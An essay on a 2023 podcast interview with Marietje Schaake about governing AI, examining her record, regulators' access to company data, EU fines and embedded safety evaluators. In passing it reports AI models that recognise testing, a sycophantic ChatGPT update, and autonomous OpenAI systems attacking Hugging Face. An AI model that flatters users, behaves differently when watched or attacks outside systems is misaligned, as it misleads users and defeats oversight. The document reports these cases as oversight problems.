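# Marietje Schaake on Your Undivided Attention: "Can We Govern AI?" (2023)

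## The interview and its background

The Center for Humane Technology's *Can We Govern AI?* (2023) is a podcast interview about whether governments can regulate artificial intelligence effectively. The host, Tristan Harris, is a former Google designer who co-founded the Center, a nonprofit that studies the commercial incentives behind new technologies. The guest, Marietje Schaake, is a Dutch politician who sat in the European Parliament for ten years and then joined Stanford University. The Center released the interview on 21 April 2023 as episode 66 of its series *Your Undivided Attention*. It lasts 39 minutes and 47 seconds.

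At the time, neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law regulating AI. The EU's AI Act was still a draft under negotiation, and an American company could release a chatbot to millions of people without asking any agency for permission. Harris opens by asking how anyone can govern something uncontrollable or unpredictable. According to the Center's fairly hopeful summary, Schaake answers that AI is harder to regulate than most products, but that governments already regulate other complicated industries tolerably well. Much will depend, in this summary, on whether they pay for enforcement, which means investigating whether companies obey the law and penalising those that don't.

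### The spring of 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. The Center for Humane Technology's keywords for the episode include OpenAI, Microsoft and Bard, so the interview evidently covered the competition between these companies.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories, including Harris, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. A month later, no leading laboratory had agreed to the pause. In his conversation with Schaake, Harris presents regulation as a second option alongside the pause.

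The signatories wanted regulation as well as a pause, and called for developers to spend the six months working with policymakers on new regulatory authorities and liability rules. A government can impose a pause with a single order that is fairly easy to understand, but regulation needs a legislature that can agree on a text, an agency with enough staff to apply it, and a way to find out what companies are doing when they don't want to disclose it. Schaake had spent much of her career on these practical problems.

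Harris's argument about AI grew out of an earlier one about social media. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story*, Harris was a design ethicist at Google in the early 2010s and grew worried about products built to capture attention. Harris's slide presentation urging designers to minimise distraction went viral and launched a movement called Time Well Spent. In 2018 Harris founded the Center with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. The Center argued that a race for attention pushed social media companies into harmful designs, whatever their staff intended. When generative AI arrived, the Center made the same argument about the race between AI companies.

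The best-known product of that turn was "The AI Dilemma", a talk that Harris and Raskin gave in March 2023. The Center recommends it alongside the Schaake episode and says it covers existing AI capabilities and "the catastrophic risks they pose to a functional society". Listeners who had heard the talk first might have expected the interview to be similar.

Schaake had different worries. In an August 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she placed herself outside the "existential risk" school, whose main fear is that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, though she did see "a lot of reason for concern". She considered the concentration of corporate power the greatest single obstacle to reducing AI's harms, because a few companies hold the data and computing capacity and outsiders therefore cannot investigate how the systems work. She wanted AI governed democratically.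 Host and guest thus agreed on regulation for different reasons, and the case for it that the Center drew from their conversation does not depend on how likely one thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### Schaake's career, and the claim that she was "at the forefront"

Schaake studied new media, among other subjects, at the University of Amsterdam, and won a seat in the European Parliament in 2009, aged 30, for the Dutch liberal party Democrats 66 (D66). Technology was then "a very marginal subject" there, she told the Rockefeller Foundation. Many colleagues equated it with social media, which they saw as something for their children or grandchildren. She went to hacker conferences to keep up. By her account, the Arab Spring of 2011 changed this attitude. Protesters used Twitter and Facebook to organise and to document abuses, while the same platforms were also used for surveillance and censorship.

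Much of her parliamentary work followed from that. In December 2012 the Parliament adopted her report on a digital freedom strategy for EU foreign policy. She pressed for tighter export controls on surveillance technology, which European firms could sell to governments that spied on their own citizens. She founded a cross-party group on digital policy. She also worked on net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider must treat all traffic alike and may not slow a rival's service or sell faster delivery.

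She announced in September 2018 that she would not seek a third term, having lost the contest to lead her party's list by 45 per cent to 55, and she left Parliament in 2019. The Center introduces her as having been "at the forefront of crafting tech regulations for the EU" and goes on to discuss two laws from 2022. The Digital Services Act covers how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and risks to society, and the Digital Markets Act sets rules of conduct for the largest platforms. Schaake had no vote on either law, or on the AI Act, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed all three after she left. It proposed the first two in December 2020, almost a year and a half after she gave up her seat, and the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two years before the episode came out.

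The description is fair for the laws of her own time, though here too her admirers have overstated her role. When it announced her appointment, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center credited her with having "initiated the net neutrality law now in effect throughout Europe". Under EU procedure, the Commission initiates laws of this sort, and it had proposed the telecommunications package in 2013. In April 2014, Schaake won the Parliament's support for amendments that wrote net neutrality into the package. Access Now, a digital rights organisation whose board she later joined, calls her "a key leader" on the law, which seems about right. The EU did not finish revising the surveillance export rules until 2021, when she was already in California.

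Schaake is still a useful source on the newer laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. She knew how such laws get through the Parliament, and she had argued in print for a Europe-wide response to powerful algorithms as early as 2018. But she speaks about the two acts as an informed commentator who had helped prepare the ground for them, and a listener who thought she had drafted them would give her judgment the wrong kind of weight.

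At Stanford she became international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and international policy fellow at the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *Marietje Schaake*, a career profile on The Org, gives her start date as November 2019. She was a critic of corporate power working in Silicon Valley, and she has said that at first she was "very much swimming against the current". In 2020 she wrote a report for the Rockefeller Foundation on why democratic institutions need more access to information about AI. In 2022 an AI system wrongly described her as a terrorist, which gave her a more personal interest in the subject. The New York Times later reported the episode, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Marietje Schaake* page still lists it among her press coverage.

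In 2023, after the interview, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Schaake to an advisory body on AI. She also sat on its executive committee, according to the author's note to her *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle*. In 2024 she published *The Tech Coup*, a book about the power of technology companies over democratic states.

### Two ties a listener should know about

Schaake was already known to the organisation interviewing her. The Center for Humane Technology's undated *Team and Board* page lists her under "Founding Allies, Key Advisors & Community". Her entry gives the Stanford title she took up in 2019 and has since given up, so its wording dates from after her move there, but that doesn't show whether she was already on the list in April 2023. The word "founding" suggests an early connection but doesn't prove one. The connection was probably also loose, because the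 position is unpaid and the same list includes a co-founder of Pinterest and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex.

Schaake's other tie is easier to date. On 17 April 2023, four days before the episode appeared, she announced that she would become a special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. Table.Media's *Technology geopolitics* (2023) reported the announcement the next day. Podcasters usually record some time before release, so the appointment may not have been public when she and Harris spoke. A Financial Times column from the same year and SCAI's *Marietje Schaake*, a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI that December, both give her the title.

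The job seems to have ended by the following spring. The European Commission's *Role of special advisers* lists one adviser for Vestager, who is not Schaake, and most contracts on the list begin on 1 April 2024. Schaake may have had a one-year contract that lapsed, though this is an inference from the dates. By 2025 the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Marietje Schaake* biography described the role in the past tense. The job cannot have taken much of her time, since the Commission's special advisers work about 25 days a year on average, some without pay. Each signs a declaration that the work does not conflict with their other activities.

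The Center's description of the episode leaves out both Schaake's tie to the Center and her post advising Vestager. The tie to the Center matters mostly because it suggests a conversation between allies, in which the host has little reason to press hard on weak points. The tie to Vestager bears more directly on the argument. Vestager was the commissioner in charge of competition policy, and two of the points that the Center drew from the interview are that Europe is ahead of the United States and that enforcers deserve more power and money. An adviser to a European enforcer has an obvious interest in both. But Schaake's brief was technology geopolitics, not enforcement, and she had been calling for stronger public control of technology companies well before Vestager took her on. I would be surprised if a part-time post announced in the same week had changed her mind about anything. Still,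 the Center could easily have disclosed the ties in a sentence.

### What the Center recorded

Anyone who wants to know exactly what Schaake said has to listen to the audio. Little is publicly available in writing beyond the Center for Humane Technology's episode page, which has a short description, some links, a correction to a remark about the history of antitrust law, and five takeaways. The podcast app Metacast offers a transcript to people who install it, but its open page for the episode only repeats the description.

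The takeaways are therefore the Center's wording. They preserve the conclusions and drop most of what would help a reader to judge them: the examples, the hedges, and any objection Harris may have raised. Put plainly, they are these:

1. AI is harder to regulate than other technologies, because companies keep their data to themselves, the products change constantly and differ from one user to the next, and a firm based in one country reaches people on the other side of the world.
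2. This complexity is no reason to give up, since chemicals, finance and food are also complicated and regulation of them mostly works.
3. The United States is behind the European Union, whose Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act address the business models of technology companies, though both laws have yet to prove themselves.
4. Enforcers need stronger powers, larger budgets and penalties that hurt, because a company worth $200 billion can treat a $3 billion fine as a cost of doing business.
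5. The next ten years will be crucial for AI policy, since most of the important rules are still in preparation, and they will succeed only if they can adapt to new threats and if governments enforce them rigorously.

Together, the Center's takeaways make an argument about democratic oversight, meaning the ability of elected bodies, regulators, courts, journalists and the public to find out what companies do and hold them to account. An interview Schaake gave to the Rockefeller Foundation four months later provides a partial check on whether the argument is hers. In it, she called the regulatory challenges of AI "so individualized, so fluid, and so proprietary", which is almost word for word the Center's opening takeaway. She also asked whether governments were enforcing the policies they already had, the same concern as in the takeaways on penalties and on the coming decade. The comparison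 with chemicals, finance and food does not appear in that interview, so it rests on the Center's summary alone.

The Center promises in its description that the episode will cover how to keep national security from becoming "a justification for sacrificing civil rights", but none of the summary's five takeaways addresses this. The question is a good one for Schaake, who spent years on surveillance exports, and she may well have answered it at length.

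## Why AI is hard for lawmakers to oversee

The Center for Humane Technology lists these obstacles to oversight: private data, changing and personalised products, and companies that operate from abroad. These obstacles can combine. Suppose that in March a Dutch regulator asks an American company's chatbot 500 questions about extreme dieting, and it answers all of them sensibly. The company updates the chatbot in April. In May the chatbot gives a plan for a dangerous fast to a fifteen-year-old girl in Rotterdam who has chatted with it for months. When an inspector types her question into a new account, the chatbot responds with a warning and a helpline number.

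### Data in private hands

To find out what happened, the regulator needs the girl's conversations, a record of what the company changed in April, the results of any tests it ran before releasing the update, and perhaps the data on which it trained the model. The company has all of these. An inspector with no legal power to demand them can only question the chatbot, and can't tell whether the fasting plan was rare or one of thousands, which the company could probably find out by searching its logs. A journalist is even worse off, and has to rely on leaks and on families willing to share transcripts.

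Lawmakers also lack information earlier, when they decide whether to have a rule at all. Schaake calls this the "information deficit". In Robin AI's *EP 2 with Marietje Schaake, former member of the European Parliament* (2025), she complains of "a lot of guessing" and of depending on what companies choose to share "at a moment that is good for them". A parliament that doesn't know how often chatbots give children dangerous advice can't tell whether a law against it is urgent, or later, whether the law worked.

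She doesn't think documents alone would be enough. In an August 2023 interview with the Rockefeller Foundation, she said engineers at AI companies had told her that even they struggled to understand their products, and she concluded that outsiders must be able to probe the systems themselves. In January 2024, on Future Hindsight's *Make A.I. Work for Democracy*, she added that society lacks a public-interest assessment of the models because researchers can't see into them. The deficit is therefore larger than the Center's takeaway suggests, because some of the missing information isn't in anyone's files and someone has to produce it by experiment.

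Governments have also become less able to use the information they get. In *Is Digitisation Killing Democracy?*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast episode recorded after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, Schaake described a downward spiral in which a government outsources its computing, loses the staff who understood it, and then has to outsource the next system too. She gave the example of the Dutch tax authority, which failed to replace an outdated computer system within the planned six years. Parliament could still pass tax laws, but it could not expect the authority to implement them. The example involves old tax software rather than AI, and it is weak evidence about corporate secrecy. But even if a regulator received the chatbot's full test records, it would still need staff who could understand them.

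### Products that keep changing

The March test covered only the March version, so to rely on it in May, the regulator would need notice of every significant update and a way to repeat the questions. Companies sometimes release flawed updates. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company admitted that its routine tests had missed the problem.

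Personalisation is harder to deal with. A chatbot's answer depends on the model, the company's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, stored notes about the user. Answers also usually involve some randomness, so the same person can ask twice and get different replies. An inspector with a new account is in effect testing a different product from the one the girl used on her old account. The inspector could invent hundreds of users, each with a long history, and count how many receive the fasting plan. But to know whether the invented users resemble real ones, the inspector needs the company's records, which are other people's private conversations.

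Some models also recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons why a test shortly before release is not enough. The point is hard to dispute, although Apollo, a safety laboratory that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, has an interest in selling more thorough tests.

### Companies in another country

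If the Dutch regulator now writes to the company in San Francisco, the regulator needs someone who is obliged to answer and a way to put pressure on the company if it refuses. Italy's data protection authority showed one way to apply that pressure in the weeks around the episode's release. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI, which had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

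The order worked because Italy is a market companies want to keep. A country of two million people has less leverage. A regulator also learns little about how a model works by shutting the service down.

On Computer Says Maybe, Schaake answered that like-minded governments should work together. She had come to see the old argument that only global rules could help as a way to make sure there would be none, and she suggested that the EU might cooperate with California while the federal government stayed out. Distance looks like the easiest of the obstacles to overcome. Medicines and cars cross borders too, and a legislature can bind any company that serves its residents, as the EU's technology laws do. Customs officers can't stop a software update at a port, but a regulator can fine the company or order the service off the market.

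### The comparison with food, chemicals and finance

The Center reassures anyone discouraged by this that regulation of chemicals, finance and food works "for the most part". In each of these industries, the law makes companies produce information. A firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU must register data about it before selling it. Banks must open their books to supervisors, some of whom work permanently on the premises. Food companies must be able to trace their ingredients and recall unsafe products.

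The Center's verdict is fair if the alternative is no regulation at all, but it is less reassuring to someone who worries mainly about rare and very large failures. The 2008 financial crisis happened while supervisors were watching the banks, and American manufacturers of PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", had evidence of harm decades before regulators restricted them.

In its description of the episode, the Center asks what makes AI different from airplanes, pharmaceuticals and food, but in the takeaway it treats food as a similar case. Medicines and aircraft are a harder test of the analogy, because an authority approves a fixed product before anyone may sell it. A drug maker tests one substance at stated doses for a named disease, and needs permission to change the formula afterwards. An aircraft maker needs approval for a design and for major changes to it.

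Chatbots are harder to test than drugs, which are tried against a named disease. People use chatbots to write software, do homework and talk about their marriages, and no trial could cover all of that. A chatbot's makers may not know what it can do, either. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues took an OpenAI model that was already on sale and found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised its score on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18 per cent to 79.

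Medicines also do little harm to the public before they leave the factory, whereas Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks from AI may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. It cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says that testing the finished version could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development.

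Still, approval before sale is less rigid than the comparison implies. Doctors prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, and Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI submit a plan of future changes and the tests each must pass, and authorises the plan in advance. A similar scheme might have caught the chatbot's April update if the tests had included long conversations with teenagers.

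Approval also gives little assurance when the authority has to rely on the company's account. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation authority, whose officials did not fully understand the plane's new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The duties in these regimes that transfer best to AI are those that don't depend on a fixed product: disclosing changes, testing against agreed standards and reporting serious incidents. The Dutch regulator could have used all three, whereas a one-off licence would have covered only the March version of the chatbot.

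### Acting before the harm is clear

In its description of the episode, the Center warns in its own words that if governments wait for more harm before regulating, "it may be too late". Schaake's closest statement in her later interviews is narrower. She said on Future Hindsight that governments cannot wait for AI to affect employment before working out which sectors and people it will hit hardest. Someone could agree with that and still want to delay legislation.

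Governments often wrote the rules the Center admires after disasters, which complicates its argument. The US Congress first required drug makers to show that new products were safe in 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, it also required them to show that drugs worked. Waiting was terrible for the victims, but it gave legislators a clear idea of what they had to prevent. Rules drafted early can leave gaps. For example, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many tasks and build into many products. Legislators had to add such rules during the negotiations.

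David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough to control it well, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Which problem matters more depends largely on whether people can undo the harm. When an update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI was able to withdraw it in a few days. But nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and thousands of people have copied them.

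Another problem with waiting for evidence is that the companies have most of it, so a government that waits may be no better informed in five years. This makes duties to disclose and to report incidents easier to defend at an early stage than bans or detailed design rules. Such duties supply the facts that cautious legislators want, and they do comparatively little harm if the fears prove wrong. Schaake also argued in 2025, on Computer Says Maybe, that a first set of rules need not be perfect, because governments can observe the results and correct the rules, and that people scrutinise new proposals much more than the status quo. She may be too optimistic about correction, since legislatures are often slow to reopen a law, and companies that have paid to comply with it may not want it changed.

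### What outsiders can see now

Since 2023, outsiders have gained some access by legal right, mainly in the EU, and some because companies have agreed to it. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data, such as figures on what it recommends to teenagers. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data. The platform may ask for changes on grounds of security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

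This route opened only in October 2025. A separate provision covers data that is already public, and the Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Article 40 is of limited use for AI, however. It applies only to research into risks to society, and only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators had social media in mind. A standalone chatbot falls outside the article unless the Commission designates it too.

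The AI Act covers the models themselves. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data, using a template that covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Journalists get only the summary, which might show that a model was trained on dieting forums, but not what the chatbot tells a girl in Rotterdam.

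The closest inspection made public, however, depends on company consent. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, examine their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

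Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. It therefore shows the evidence to METR, which publishes conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

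METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, some of them uncomfortable for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learn something they would not otherwise know, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

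OpenAI has loosened its terms for outside testers. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get written approval before publishing. A year later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI had already set out the areas it wanted assessors to examine and asked for time to fix problems before publication.

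The new arrangements still leave OpenAI with considerable control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will report any refusals. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

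None of this amounts to the access that Altman promised, and Transluce says its own pilot falls short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

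Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor's powers come from statute, and the bank can't end them. The objection seems right, although METR has so far published more about the inside of an AI company than any regulator has. The evaluators' assignments also leave out most of what would trouble the Dutch regulator. They look for models that deceive their developers or speed up AI research, and haven't been asked to check dieting advice for teenagers. The regulator would have to use the law to check that, and under the AI Act the power to examine a general-purpose model belongs to the Commission in Brussels.

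## Company power and the penalties meant to check it

If the Commission examines the model and finds that the San Francisco company broke the law, it can impose a fine. The Center for Humane Technology, summarising Schaake, doubts that fines matter much to companies that large unless the fines are much heavier than usual.

In later interviews, Schaake explained how a tech company's power reinforces itself. A company with a popular product earns money and collects data from its users. It spends the money on computers, lobbyists, and engineers who might otherwise have worked for a regulator. Its next product is then easier to build and harder to restrict. In *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?*, a September 2024 episode of the podcast Capitalisn't, she called this combination "an accelerator that can keep them ahead of the curve". She argued that the leading AI companies built their models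 on advantages they had acquired while hardly anyone was regulating them.

That describes Google and Meta better than OpenAI, which had only a few hundred employees when it released ChatGPT. But OpenAI trained its models with Microsoft's money and in Microsoft's data centres, and Anthropic later got both from Amazon and Google, so the newcomers still depended on companies like those Schaake had in mind.

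Schaake uses the word "lobbying" to cover much more than visits to politicians. She told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting the Tech Coup* (2024), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, that companies also sponsor academics and think tanks, which shapes how the public thinks about technology. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts Capitalisn't, asked whether anyone at Stanford had put pressure on her. She said no, though she thought organisers might sometimes have added a speaker with the opposite view, which she considered healthy.

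Public authorities have far less money than the companies they regulate. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles competition and consumer protection across most of the American economy, had a budget of about $430 million. Meta took in that much from sales in a little over a day. The European Commission charges the largest platforms a fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it set the total for 2023 at about €45 million. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom worked on general-purpose models. Schaake called hiring there "a bit of a rocky road", since the EU struggles to pay enough to attract people with the right skills.

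These comparisons are striking but slightly unfair, because an enforcer doesn't need to be as rich as the company it investigates. The number of cases it can run at once and the time each one takes matter more.

### What a $3 billion fine costs

The Center's example is a $3 billion fine on a company worth $200 billion, or 1.5 per cent of its value. But EU law measures fines against a company's turnover, meaning its yearly sales, rather than the market value of its shares. If this company's turnover were $50 billion, the same fine would be 6 per cent of turnover, which is the most the DSA allows, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The fine the Center presents as painless could therefore be the heaviest available under one of the two laws it describes as ahead of America's.

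The Digital Markets Act (DMA) has a higher ceiling of 10 per cent, as TechCentral.ie reported in *Apple, Meta hit with combined €700m in fines for Digital Markets Act* (2025). For the imaginary company, the maximum fine is $5 billion, or $10 billion if it repeats a similar offence within eight years.

How much a $3 billion fine hurts the company depends on its profit. At a 20 per cent margin, the company would make $10 billion a year, so the fine would take more than three months' profit. Shareholders would notice that, and "a cost of doing business" understates its effect.

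Turnover can be a poor guide for AI companies, however. In October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, in a year when it expected sales of about $13 billion. The AI Act generally caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of turnover. The maximum on those sales would have been about $390 million, less than a thousandth of the company's valuation, so the Center's complaint is stronger for OpenAI than in its own example.

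### When a fine changes behaviour

Economists usually analyse penalties with a sum that Gary Becker made standard in 1968. If *p* is the chance that a company will have to pay, *F* the fine and *G* what it gains from breaking the rule, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when

*p* × *F* > *G*

If a breach earns the company with $50 billion in turnover an extra $1 billion a year, and the regulator needs four years to reach a decision, the company gains $4 billion. The DSA's maximum fine of $3 billion cannot deter it then, even if it is certain to pay. The DMA's maximum of $5 billion deters it only if the chance of paying is above 80 per cent, and the $10 billion maximum for repeat offenders only if the chance is above 40 per cent. If the regulator decides within a year, the gain is $1 billion, and the DSA fine deters the company if the chance of paying is above one in three.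 Faster decisions can deter as much as higher maximum fines, which is probably the best argument for giving enforcers more staff.

At least one company, Meta, seems to have made a similar calculation. In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents. According to one of them, the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Meta's spokesman said the documents gave a selective picture. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, which had produced billions of impressions in the EU. The maximum fine, six per cent of Meta's turnover, would be about $12 billion. A fine near that amount would undermine the reported calculation, but one as small as Meta's last EU fine, €200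 million, would confirm it.

An order to change conduct works differently, because the regulator has already caught the company by the time it issues one. Under the DMA, a company that ignores an order risks a further penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For the imaginary company, that penalty could reach almost $7 million a day, more than the $2.7 million a day it earns from the breach, so it should obey even if the original fine was trivial. Orders therefore matter most when a breach is lucrative and investigations are slow, but the regulator has to describe exactly what must stop and then check that it has.

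### The fines so far

Since the interview the European Commission has imposed several fines that test the argument. These are the main ones from April 2025 to July 2026:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Ceiling, as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | 10% |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | 10% |
| September 2025 | Google | Antitrust | €2.95 billion | 10% |
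| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | 6% |
| May 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million | 6% |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million | 6% |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million (two fines) | 10% |

Apple and Meta paid a small fraction of what the law allowed. The fines in the European Commission's *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) each came to about a seventh of one per cent of the company's turnover the year before. X is much smaller, and its fine may have been larger relative to its sales. It is privately owned, but outside estimates put its sales at two to three billion dollars a year, which would make its fine around 5 per cent of sales. The AliExpress penalty is the largest yet under the DSA, according to Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026).

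Google's advertising case is the closest to the Center's example. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising services over competitors' (*Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). The fine was worth $3.47 billion (converted in Tamsut, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*, 2025). But Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth more than ten times as much as the company in the example. The fine was about 1 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 sales, or 13 days' profit.

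Companies did change some of their conduct, though. Apple rewrote its European App Store terms in June 2025, and Meta agreed to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) records that Google had already begun testing a new layout for search results and had changed its terms for app developers. In November 2026 Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal posts, which had sometimes taken users 20 clicks, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026). Nobody can say how much of this the companies would have done without the threat of a penalty, but it is more than they would do if they treated fines merely as a business expense.

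Google's record is less encouraging. In 2017 the Commission fined it €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results and ordered it to stop. Nine years later, the Commission found that Google was again favouring its own services, including shopping. Value the Markets' *Google hit with $3.5 billion fine from European Union* reports that EU officials had earlier thought fines and orders had let Google carry on in a different form, and that only a forced sale of part of its advertising business would work.

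When the Commission fined Google, it gave the company 60 days to propose its own remedy. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said a sale still appeared to be the only effective remedy, as quoted in PPC Land's *European Commission imposes €2.95 billion fine on Google for ad tech abuse*. That November, Google proposed a remedy that would keep its ad tech business intact.

Appeals weaken deterrence further. Google said it would appeal the advertising fine, Apple challenged its own in the EU's General Court, and AliExpress plans to appeal too, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026). Such cases take years, and the companies sometimes win. In September 2024 the court annulled a €1.49 billion fine the Commission had imposed on Google in 2019. *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* (Paganini, 2026) puts Google's total EU competition penalties at €10.38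 billion, which adds up only if the annulled fine is excluded.

### The correction about antitrust law

The Center for Humane Technology published one correction to the interview, concerning Schaake's statement that US antitrust laws were a century ahead of the EU's. The first American statute, the Sherman Act, dates from 1890, 67 years before the 1957 Treaty of Rome, which contained the European competition rules. Measuring from the Sherman Act to the EU's first merger regulation, in 1989, gives nearly a century but compares different kinds of law. Schaake was also imprecise about the dates in 2024, when she described competition law to Hendrix as "a century-old regulation in both the US and the EU".

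The error matters little. America's law is much older than Europe's either way, so longer experience cannot explain why Europe now regulates technology companies more strictly.

Schaake doesn't expect antitrust to solve the problem. She complained on Capitalisn't that people hope for better protection of democracy as a side effect of economic rules. The advertising case supports her, since even a forced sale would give a regulator no information about what a chatbot says to teenagers. But she also told Hendrix that none of Europe's measures adequately tackled the companies' power, and here she may be underestimating antitrust, because a forced sale is one of the few legal measures that make a company smaller.

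### Chief executives and the rules

Schaake thinks companies gain as much at the start of the process, when lawmakers are deciding what to forbid, as they do at the end, when penalties are imposed. She made this case in a mid-2023 Financial Times column, which Today in the Markets reposted as *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She asked readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complicated for lawmakers, so banks should write their own rules on money laundering. He would be "laughed out of the room", she wrote. Yet senators had asked Sam Altman of OpenAI to suggest who might run an AI regulator.

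Her best evidence is Altman's conduct. Days after telling Congress he welcomed regulation, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over its regulations, then backed down and promised to open an office there. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had argued that only companies had the expertise to design safeguards. She wrote in response that lawmakers also regulate farming and medicine without being experts in either.

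Schaake's banking comparison reflects worse on governments than she suggests. In 2004 banking supervisors agreed on the international Basel II rules, which would let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. This supports her warning about self-regulation, but it also shows how readily regulators defer to an industry that understands its products better than they do.

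Elsewhere in the column, Schaake is too suspicious. She suggests that executives who signed a statement comparing AI's dangers to nuclear war may have wanted mainly to steer the debate. But the first two signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were scientists who were not selling a chatbot.

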